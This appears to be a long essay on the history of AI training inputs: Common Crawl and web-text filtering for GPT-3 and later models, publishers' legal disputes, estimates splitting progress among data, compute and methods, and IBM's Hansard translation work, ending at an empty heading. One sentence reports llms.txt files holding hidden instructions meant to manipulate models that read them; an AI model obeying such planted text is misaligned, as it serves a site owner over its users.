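ImageNet also relied on votes, but Li's team paid for them and asked a definite question, such as whether a picture showed a Burmese cat. Reddit users voted on whether they liked a link, so their votes, like the pages, were produced for another purpose. The classifier then applied their preferences to many more pages than they had seen. WebText2 supplied only 19 billion tokens to GPT-3, but pages resembling those in WebText were much more likely to be among the 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Baack objects that Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group and include some toxic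 communities, whose favourite links are probably among the classifier's examples of good pages.

Wikipedia's volunteers supplied a similar quality signal. They had checked and corrected articles for readers, and OpenAI used those articles both as training text and as examples for the classifier.

EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models and datasets, used the same method in *The Pile* (2021). It extended the Reddit links to 2020 and trained a classifier on them to filter Common Crawl. Baack notes that EleutherAI set the classifier's threshold for "high quality" text according to how much text it needed.

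### GPT-3's mixture

OpenAI combined the filtered Common Crawl text with four smaller collections. The figures below are from the GPT-3 paper, except the third column, which is calculated from the second. The paper identifies the two book collections only as internet-based.

| Source | Tokens, in billions | Share of all tokens | Share of training | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
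| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

Writers on GPT-3 give two different figures for Common Crawl's share, and both are right. Baack writes that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, which supplied 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens available. The New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, used 60%, which is Common Crawl's share of the tokens used in training. The two figures differ because OpenAI drew more often on the sources it considered better. Training covered 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion came from Common Crawl. That is 44% of the 410 billion available, so more than half of the filtered Common Crawl text was never used, while Wikipedia was used more than three times over.

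(The weights add up to 101% because of rounding. WebText2's row has a larger problem: 22% of 300 billion is 66 billion, or nearly three and a half readings of 19 billion tokens, not 2.9. Rounding can't account for that, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.)

Taken literally, Baack's claim that GPT-3 would have been impossible without Common Crawl is too strong. The other four sources held 89 billion tokens, so OpenAI could have reached 300 billion training tokens by using them 3.4 times on average, as often as it used Wikipedia. The model would probably have been worse, because 62% of its text would have come from a single collection of books. But OpenAI could also have crawled the web itself, as it later did. Common Crawl may have saved OpenAI a year or two, though nobody has estimated how long the delay would have been.

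According to Baack, the most open language models came from researchers and small companies that could not have collected terabytes of web pages on their own. They relied on Common Crawl, much as university laboratories relied on gaming GPUs. Baack reviewed 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that 64% used filtered Common Crawl text, as Bakshi (2024) reports in *Paper Summary*, citing the Mozilla report. BigScience, an international project, wanted a more carefully chosen multilingual dataset but included Common Crawl anyway, because leaving it out would have made its model hard to compare with earlier ones.

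### Which filtering works

The fair way to compare filters is to train the same network on the same number of tokens from each and run the same tests. EleutherAI trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile, on a lightly filtered version of Common Crawl and on raw Common Crawl text. The Pile mixes 22 sources, including scientific papers and books, and only 18% of it is filtered Common Crawl text. Models trained on the Pile did significantly better across many kinds of text, which seemed to show that a training set needs carefully chosen sources besides the web.

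The Falcon team later found, however, that models trained only on web text outperformed models trained on the Pile, as long as the team had properly filtered the text and removed duplicates. It extracted five trillion tokens from Common Crawl this way, about twelve times as many as OpenAI had in 2020. The two findings are compatible, because EleutherAI had compared the Pile with raw or only lightly filtered web text. Much of the advantage of hand-picked sources evidently came from the poor quality of the web text used in the comparison.

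DataComp-LM turned such comparisons into a benchmark in 2024. It fixes the training method, and contestants compete over how to select text from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, the reverse of ImageNet's competition, where contestants all had the same pictures and brought their own methods. The organisers supply recipes for models with between 412 million and 7 billion weights, and 53 tests to run on them. Their experiments showed that scoring pages with a trained model was the key to a good training set. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens selected this way, got 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects on which guessing gets 25%. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) also describes work on refining web text at scale.

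These results support the choice OpenAI made in 2020, but they measure only performance on tests, and exams like MMLU test textbook knowledge. Filtering for pages that resemble textbooks will produce good scores on them even if it discards most of the ways people write. Baack also repeats a warning from earlier research that a filter applied too aggressively selects pages with superficial features that the classifier scores highly, whether or not the pages are good.

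Common Crawl has since taken on some of the conversion itself. In 2025 it began to publish IBM's quality and subject ratings alongside its pages, so users can select medical or educational text without building a classifier. It still follows its old rule of removing nothing on grounds of quality. In 2026 it released CommonLID, a benchmark in 109 languages for programs that identify a page's language. Mistakes at that early step can lose pages, which matters most for languages that have few.

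### What the archive leaves out, and what the filters remove

Common Crawl's archive covers a very small part of the internet. People sometimes describe language models as having read the entire internet, but Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that this is "absolutely not true" of the archive. The archive is also not a representative sample. Most of the text is English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. Ranking by links favours sites that are already well connected, so communities with little presence online tend to be missing. Facebook and other big social networks have blocked the crawler for years, so a large share of everyday writing is missing too.

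The archive also contains hate speech and pornography, and the usual filters handle them badly. C4's list of forbidden words was meant to remove pornography, but it also removed harmless pages by and for gay and transgender people. Word lists tend to make this mistake because a page of health advice and a pornographic page may share a word. Hateful pages can also get through if they avoid the listed words. Researchers found much offensive material in LAION-400M, a set of images and captions from Common Crawl that had been filtered.

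The text was free, but some of the work of cleaning it was left until after the main training. At that stage, developers pay people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce the sort of answer that gets high ratings. Some of these raters are low-paid, and Baack points out that raters often have precarious jobs.

Web text also makes testing less reliable, because it contains many of the tests. The GPT-3 team tried to remove any training text that overlapped with its benchmarks, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. To measure the effect, the team rescored GPT-3 on only the questions with no overlap. On a quarter of the benchmarks, over half the questions were potentially contaminated, but most scores barely changed. For the Winograd test of common sense, the team found 132 of the 273 problems in the training text in a different format,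 and the score on the clean questions was 2.6% lower. The team admitted that the comparison isn't conclusive, because the clean questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

### The publishers' dispute

The people who wrote the pages had no say in how their text was collected or used. Few noticed while researchers were the main users, but by 2023 companies were selling products trained on the archive.

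In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had been supplying AI companies with millions of paywalled news articles. PPC Land's summary of the investigation lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that could train on them. Reisner also wrote that Common Crawl appeared to have lied to publishers who had asked it to delete their articles.

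Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), denying that it had lied or gone behind paywalls. Its crawler doesn't log in to sites, identifies itself by name (CCBot), and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may visit.

The two accounts of paywalls may conflict less than they appear to. Some news sites send the whole article to every visitor, then use a script in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers. A crawler that only saves the page's code would get the full text without evading anything. Publishers can fairly reply that a reader would still have had to pay.

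In its reply, Common Crawl concedes that it can't edit its old files without breaking them, so it leaves removed pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. A publisher that searches for its articles may see "no captures" even though the text is still in files that anyone can download. Common Crawl calls this standard archiving practice and denies trying to deceive anyone. Whether it misled anyone depends on what it told each publisher, and the correspondence isn't public. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that The Atlantic found articles from The New York Times and Danish publishers still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them.

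Common Crawl's funding is also contentious. Elbaz was once its only funder, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since donated. Common Crawl describes gifts from AI companies and other organisations as a small fraction of its operating needs and says that donors have no control over what it collects. Playwire, which sells advertising technology to publishers, claims that over 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from organisations with ties to AI companies, but gives no source. Both could be true, since a large share of one year's donations might still be a small share of total costs.

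In April 2026 a group of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out of the archive, as reported in Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, from their trade association, the News/Media Alliance, lists further demands, including terms of use that forbid AI training. In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop copying its members' protected content and delete what it already had. Digital Content Next also objected to having to opt out at all, on the ground that copyright law requires permission beforehand.

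Common Crawl's public register of opt-outs has an entry covering over 900 news websites, and its crawler, CCBot, is among the AI-related crawlers that news sites block most often. In January 2026, 79% of top news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler, according to data cited in Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*. Blocking affects only future visits to a publisher's own site, not copies already collected or copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

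### What the courts have decided

No American appeals court has ruled on whether developers may train a generative model on copyrighted text without permission. In 2025 two judges in California found the training in their cases to be fair use, but both rulings were narrow. The judge in the case against Meta tied his decision to the plaintiffs and their evidence. The judge in the case against Anthropic refused to clear the company over its library of pirated books, so the source of a copy can matter as well as its use. The Pile included a large set of books from a private file-sharing site, which is hard to defend as text that people had put online for anyone to read.

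On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had trained a search engine for lawyers on about 25,000 *headnotes*, short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors had written. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains how the court weighed the four fair use factors. ROSS's purpose was commercial and much the same as Thomson Reuters' own, it took more than it needed when it could have used the court opinions themselves for free, and it harmed the market for the headnotes. Only the factual nature of the headnotes counted in ROSS's favour. The court distinguished ROSS's product from systems that generate new text, so the ruling doesn't settle the cases against OpenAI and Google.

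Part of the Third Circuit's ruling may still matter to news publishers. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the court counted harm to a developing market in which AI companies pay for headnotes as training data. If other courts apply this reasoning to news, every licence a publisher sells will help show that such a market exists, and so strengthen the case against unlicensed copying.

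The number of disputes keeps growing. Nearly 400 local newspapers in 33 states sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026 (Haeberle, 2026, *AI Copyright Wars Shift To Main Street*). In July, three publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google, alleging among other things that it trained on pirated books included in Common Crawl. Publishers have also challenged the suppliers of web text. In November, The New York Times and several regional papers accused Brave, a browser and search company, of acting as a "dealer" in scraped news (Law360, *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*).

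In a filing from October 2026, news publishers allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine and ran a secret crawler for OpenAI. This is according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026), a page from a site that campaigns for authors. The court has not ruled on the allegations. If they are true, OpenAI found a commercial substitute for Common Crawl of the kind that Elbaz had wanted to make unnecessary, and that a university could hardly have bought.

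### Whether the text is still free

Common Crawl still publishes a new crawl every month, and anyone can download it for free. The October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages, 17% fewer than the one a year earlier. Blocking may have contributed to the drop, but Common Crawl sets its own monthly quota, so the total is weak evidence about the effect of blocking. The change in content is probably more important than the change in size, because professional news sites are among the most likely to block the crawler, and Common Crawl can replace their pages with others without shrinking the crawl.

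The free supply also depends on a few companies. Amazon hosts Common Crawl's archive, and since April 2026 Common Crawl has been testing Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy, as a second source for some of its crawls.

Some of the text is also no longer the by-product it was in 2016. Common Crawl now advises site owners on how to stay visible to AI systems, and some owners write text for machines. Its July 2026 crawl contained 584,107 llms.txt files, which describe a website for language models. A plugin had produced two thirds of them, and a few contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate models that read them.

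## The argument over data, hardware and methods, 2001 to 2026

Researchers have argued since at least 2001 about which input machine learning had lacked. ImageNet, gaming chips and Common Crawl each supplied something different, and someone who studies only one of them can easily conclude that it was the missing input. Early participants in the debate mostly listed successes that favoured one input, while more recent ones have tried to measure how much each input added.

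### More text, even if it is messy

By 2001 hundreds of billions of words were online, but researchers still tuned and compared most language programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tried several learning methods on far more text. The methods had to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". The task needed no hand labelling, because the writer of an edited text has nearly always chosen the right word. All the methods were still improving at a billion words. Data Skeptic's *Very Large Corpora and Zipf's Law* credits the paper with popularising the somewhat surprising idea that supplying more examples is enough to improve accuracy on many language tasks. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between designing methods and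 collecting text.

They acknowledged that labels usually aren't free. Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, later advised people in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) to use existing large-scale data instead of hoping for annotated data that wasn't available. For example, a program could learn which words are related in meaning from search queries or tables on web pages, which people had produced for their own reasons.

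Halevy and colleagues' main example was a corpus that Google released in 2006, with counts of every sequence of up to five words in a trillion words of web text. It was a million times the size of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection from Brown University. They admitted that it was in some ways a step backwards, since it was full of spelling mistakes and incomplete sentences, but they thought its size made up for this.

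Later history supports only half of their advice. Language models do learn from unlabelled web text, but laboratories discard most of it before training, and Deng and colleagues found that sorted pictures worked better than raw search results. The advice also came from researchers at Google, which had more text than almost anyone else, so it was easier for Google to follow than for a university.

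### Wissner-Gross's six cases

In 2016 the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross asked why computer vision, which two of AI's founders had expected to solve in a summer, had taken half a century. He suggested in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* that the field had been short of good datasets. His evidence was six well-publicised advances, for which he compared the age of the method with the age of the data:

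| Advance | Method | Method's age in years | Data | Data's age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news pages | 0 |
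| Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human accuracy on ImageNet, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet contest pictures | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A test suite of over 50 games | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross rounds these averages to "about eighteen" and "less than three" years and calls the difference sixfold. The unrounded averages differ by a factor of 6.8. The arithmetic is right, but I am inclined to doubt the inference, as other readers have.

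 The inference depends heavily on how he dated things and which cases he picked.

He dates a dataset from its latest edition but a method from its earliest ancestor, and he describes five of the six systems as using a "variant" of an earlier method. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because they were updated in 2010, although they included Wikipedia, which was nine years old by then. GoogLeNet was a deeper network related to AlexNet. If its method dates from AlexNet instead of from the 1980s, the lag for the method is two years, compared with four for the data.

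Google collected its translation text in the same year as the result it explains. A team that gathers data for a project will usually get its result soon afterwards, so a lag of zero is little evidence of whether a lack of data had been holding back progress.

Wissner-Gross also chose his cases by their success and their publicity. A dataset that sat unused for a decade before anyone had a method for it is unlikely to appear in such a list, but Common Crawl is close to being one. GPT-3 came out in 2020, three years after the transformer and twelve years after the first crawls. Adding it as a seventh case lowers the average method lag to 16 years and raises the average data lag to 4. (One could reply that OpenAI used crawls from 2016 to 2019, which would make the data lag very short. The result again depends on the choice of date.)

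Even with perfect dates, a short lag shows only which input came last. Suppose an advance needs a method and a dataset, one arrives in year 0 and the other in year 15, and the advance follows in year 17. The lags are 17 and 2 years whichever input came first, though both were equally necessary. The comparison also omits hardware. IBM built new chess chips for Deep Blue's 1997 match, so by the same reasoning hardware held back computer chess more than the six-year-old collection of games did.

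The six cases do support the weaker claim that famous advances often rest on families of methods more than ten years old. Wissner-Gross went further and speculated that, given the right data, existing methods might pass standardised exams or the Turing test within a few years, and that datasets might even help make AI friendly. Programs did learn to pass exams, but they were transformers, which Google researchers introduced the year after he wrote.

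### Sutton and Hooker on computing power

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used the same chess match to argue instead that, over 70 years of research, general methods that can use ever more computation had worked best. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and programs that relied on search or learning overtook theirs as computers became cheaper.

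Sutton's claim is about which methods win, though people sometimes cite the essay as saying that methods don't matter. Someone still has to think of a method that makes good use of a thousand times more computation. Some evidence also suggests that better programs contributed a good deal to his own examples. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a study by Katja Grace of chess, Go and several other problems, in which gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace estimated what faster computers should have added and credited software with the rest, and she warned that her figures were probably optimistic.

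In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. In her account, neural networks lost out for decades because ordinary processors were bad at matrix multiplication, then succeeded once researchers had GPUs. Her examples from the time included capsule networks, a proposed alternative to convolutional networks that relies on unusual operations GPUs run poorly.

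Hooker's argument is hard to test, because nobody knows how well the losing ideas would have done on chips designed for them. The history of GPUs fits it only partly, since GPUs also sped up support vector machines, which lost anyway. Her worry about the future is better supported, because Nvidia and Google now design chips around matrix multiplication, so an idea that needs a different kind of computation starts at a larger disadvantage than it would have in 2005.

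### "No new ideas"

Jack Morris revived the argument for data in an essay from about 2025, which appeared as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He counts four breakthroughs since 2012 and matches each to a source of data that people had not previously used at scale:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | ImageNet |
| Transformers trained as language models | Text from the web |
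| Training on human feedback | People's judgements of which answers are good |
| Reasoning models | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s. He thinks that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers might have used an older design to learn from the same web text. He mentions a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He concludes that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it.

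That example shows that a second design can match the transformer once people know what to aim for, but not that the designs available in 2017 would have done so. Small-scale comparisons can also mislead. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between designs can nearly disappear in carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, and that better data makes the comparisons more informative. Morris also writes that transformers "unlocked" the web, which gives the method a larger role than his title does.

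### Splitting progress into compute and efficiency

Essays about famous cases can't settle how much data, hardware and methods each contribute, so researchers have tried to measure it. They usually start from *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Efficiency* is how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one's performance. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, the effect is the same as using 15 times as much compute with the old methods.

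Because the two factors multiply, their shares make sense only in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With $g_C$ for the yearly growth in compute and $g_A$ for the growth in efficiency,

$$\text{compute's share}=\frac{\ln g_C}{\ln g_C+\ln g_A}=\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5+\ln 3}=\frac{1.61}{1.61+1.10}\approx 59\%$$

If efficiency grows sixfold, compute's share falls to 47%. These figures are realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts annual growth at about fivefold for compute in the largest models and two- to sixfold for efficiency.

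Compute can also grow without better hardware, because a company can buy more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending by a factor of 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for 17% of the combined growth, spending for 38% and algorithmic efficiency for 45%.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this trend implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient, while compute grew about a million times.

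Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumed that

$$\text{capability}=k\,\ln(\text{compute})+b$$

Here $k$ is the benefit of more compute, and $b$ is the quality of everything else. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, where all the models in a family were trained in the same way. The average value of $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm of the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 a year, so each year the same capability needs about a sixth as much compute as the year before.

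The weak point is $k$. Two of the Llama families imply a yearly gain of four- or fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, later reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed tenfold, including improvements made after the main training. The table shows what these estimates imply if compute grows fivefold a year:

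| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times (1.5 to 64, as later recalculated) | 59% (28% to 80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) | 47% (29% to 100%) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (2 to 50) | 41% (29% to 70%) |

These ranges are too wide to show whether compute or efficiency contributed more, and later work hasn't narrowed them much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a factor of nearly 5,000 to compute and only 7.5 to improvements that all developers share, so compute accounts for 81% of the two combined on a log scale. But it also finds that some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others for the same capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year, though it is mainly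 about the cost of running models, not training them.

### Where better data is counted

None of these splits has a separate entry for data. More data counts as compute, and better data counts as efficiency.

The first of these follows from how researchers calculate compute:

$$\text{compute}\approx 6\times\text{weights}\times\text{tokens}$$

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which required about 3 × 10²³ operations. Doubling the text would have doubled the compute. Ho and colleagues used Shapley's rule to divide credit for the improvement from an early 2018 transformer to GPT-3, and attributed 57% to larger networks and 36% to more text. A summary that credits "compute" with over 90% of the improvement therefore includes the contribution of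 more text.

Better data is counted as algorithmic progress. In the 2025 model, $b$ rises whether a developer invents a better network or filters out more junk data. The researchers say that a "training recipe" means algorithms and data together. The 2024 paper also states that it can't distinguish better data from better use of data. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) combines algorithmic and data progress in one coefficient for simplicity. A headline about "algorithmic progress" may therefore partly describe the work of people who filter web pages or write example answers, and Ho now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

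Some gains that depend on compute are also credited to efficiency. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, using about 3% of the training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model.

ImageNet offers a cleaner measurement because its training pictures stayed the same, so better data can't explain the gains. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is slower than most estimates for language models. Better data may explain part of the difference, but the two fields differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

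### Two experiments and their different starting points

A more direct approach is to train models and change one thing at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for methods by removing individual improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times, so their effects partly overlapped.

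This was a long way short of 22,000. To look for the rest, the team compared transformers with the LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the trend gives these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
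|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Two changes thus make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues think better data might help to explain, along with smaller innovations and errors in their own extrapolation. Their largest network had 29 million weights, and Ho points out that they extended the trend over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't compare datasets.

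In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained published model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 on public text collections from the same period, in various combinations. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gain came from data.

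The two gains seem to overlap, as they did in Gundlach's experiment. Independent gains should multiply to about 44-fold, but Patel and Han's figure for both changes together, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only 15-fold over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores.

The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile did much worse than those trained on pages linked from Reddit, probably because the Pile's medical papers and legal opinions were little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The models were also small, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity to spare for junk, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones.

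The two experiments are compatible because they start from different places. Gundlach's team began with the LSTM and kept the data fixed, so the transformer dominates their result. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change in method. Together, the experiments suggest that the transformer mattered enormously, and that data improved more than designs did in the years after it. Consistent with this, one developer's account, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), reports that a new mixture of training data, introduced before any change to the network, raised all 13 of the scores it gives.

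### Methods that make scale pay

The usual defence of new methods is that extra chips and extra text would have helped much less without them, and the transformer is the best example. An LSTM has to finish with one token before it can start on the next. A transformer lets each token draw directly on the ones before it, so during training a GPU can work on every position in a text at once. Gundlach's comparison counts operations, not hours, so it leaves out this saving in time and, if anything, understates how useful the transformer was to people with GPUs.

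Patel and Han similarly caution against a simple reading of their own result. They argue that work on models mainly served to make larger amounts of compute usable. Large training runs fail in ways that small ones don't, because gradients explode or vanish, or memory runs out. An improvement that prevents such a failure may save no compute on a small model, so an experiment like theirs wouldn't detect its benefit. FlashAttention carries out the transformer's central step faster without reducing the number of operations, so a measure based on operations doesn't capture the improvement.

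*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme model of how methods and compute can depend on each other. With $T$ for training compute and $A$ for the quality of the algorithms, it amounts to

$$\text{capability}=T\times\min(A,T)$$

With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality $A$ from 4 to 8 doubles capability from 40 to 80. Raising $A$ to 10 brings capability to 100, and beyond that better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. If progress works even partly like this, dividing it into a share for methods and a share for compute is misleading, because the gain from each depends on the level of the other.

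The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. Since the design never changes, the 63% growth comes entirely from spending more on compute.

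Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because that was where the money was going. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that, with a fixed amount of compute, they might instead have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

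## Whether outsiders gave resources more often than ideas

Estimates of how much compute, data and methods contributed don't show who supplied each. Nearly all the outside contributions described so far, such as WordNet, gaming chips and Common Crawl, are resources. But they were chosen as examples of resources, so they can't show that outsiders seldom brought ideas. This section adds two older cases to broaden the sample, then compares the number of resources with the number of ideas that came from other fields.

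### Canada's bilingual parliamentary record

Canadian law requires parliament to keep the record of its proceedings, known as Hansard, in both English and French. Members speak in either language, and government translators work overnight to have both versions ready the next morning, according to the Canadian magazine The Walrus.

The government hoped computers could take over some of this work, and in 1965 it approved $1.6 million over five years for research on automatic translation. A team in Montreal wrote grammars and dictionaries, and at one point employed more than 25 linguists, lexicographers and programmers. A team in Saskatchewan, led by Kathleen and Andrew Booth, used data on how often parts of speech follow one another, and aimed for rough drafts that a person could edit. The government's Translation Bureau wanted good French and had little use for rough drafts, and the Booths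 lost their funding soon after 1972. The Montreal team built a working system for weather bulletins but never one for debates, and the project ended in 1981.

IBM's speech-recognition group collected any English text that somebody had already typed into a computer, because a speech recogniser needs estimates of which word sequences are likely. In *Twenty Years of Bitext*, Brown and Mercer (2013) recall using a physicist's letters, Associated Press stories, and about 100 million words of legal depositions from the government's antitrust case against IBM. Their colleague John Cocke heard about Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, from a stranger on a plane. In the mid-1980s a tape with fourteen years of the debates arrived at IBM, and nobody knows who sent it or whether they had permission.

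At first the group used only the English half of the Hansard data, for speech recognition and a spelling corrector. In the summer of 1987 or 1988, while their boss was on holiday, they started looking at the French half. Mercer later said they had probably moved from speech to translation because of the Hansard data.

The tape matched the two languages day by day, but the group needed matching sentences. They wrote a program that paired sentences by length, since a long sentence usually has a long translation. Brown, Cocke and colleagues report in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990) that this produced about three million pairs, of which about 99% were real translations.

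To translate a French sentence $T$, their system looked for the English sentence $S$ with the highest probability:

$$\Pr(S\mid T)=\frac{\Pr(S)\,\Pr(T\mid S)}{\Pr(T)}$$

$\Pr(S)$, estimated from counts of neighbouring words, is the probability that somebody would write the English sentence. $\Pr(T\mid S)$ is the probability that a translator would turn it into this French sentence. $\Pr(T)$ is the same for every candidate, so the system didn't need to compute it.

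Nobody had marked which French word translated which English one, so the group used a procedure called the *EM algorithm*, which alternates between guessing the matches and updating the probabilities. Suppose there are only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur", and that every French word starts out as an equally likely translation of every English one. The program splits the credit for each French word equally between the two English words in its pair. "The" gets half a point for "la" from each pair, and half a point each for "maison" and "fleur", so its probability of producing "la" rises from a third to a half. Its probability of producing "maison" is now a quarter, while that of "house" is a half. In the next round, "house" therefore gets two thirds of the credit for "maison". After more rounds the program has worked out the dictionary. (IBM's model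 also took account of word positions and of how many French words each English word tends to produce.)

The results reflected parliamentary usage. The model gave "bravo" a probability of 99.2% as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

In 1988, an anonymous reviewer of the group's first paper objected that "the crude force of computers is not science". A later test gave promising results on an easy task. The test used 73 French sentences and a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, and 48% of the translations were reasonable, while 5% matched Hansard exactly. Correcting all of them took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch.

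The mathematician Warren Weaver had already suggested statistical translation in 1949. Brown and colleagues believed that people had given it up because they lacked fast computers and machine-readable text, not because of the theoretical objections they raised at the time. Wilks (1993), a critic who thought that statistics alone wouldn't produce usable translations, still credited IBM with reminding the field that it needed to collect large amounts of data.

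Canada's own project complicates this explanation. The government had the debates, the translators and a strong reason to automate their work, but its project still failed. Its researchers had much slower computers than IBM's, and its main team used grammatical rules. IBM had statistical methods from speech recognition and could publish a system that got half its sentences wrong. Hansard was probably decisive for IBM's translation work, but it was of little use without a method that could learn from it.

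### Digits for the census

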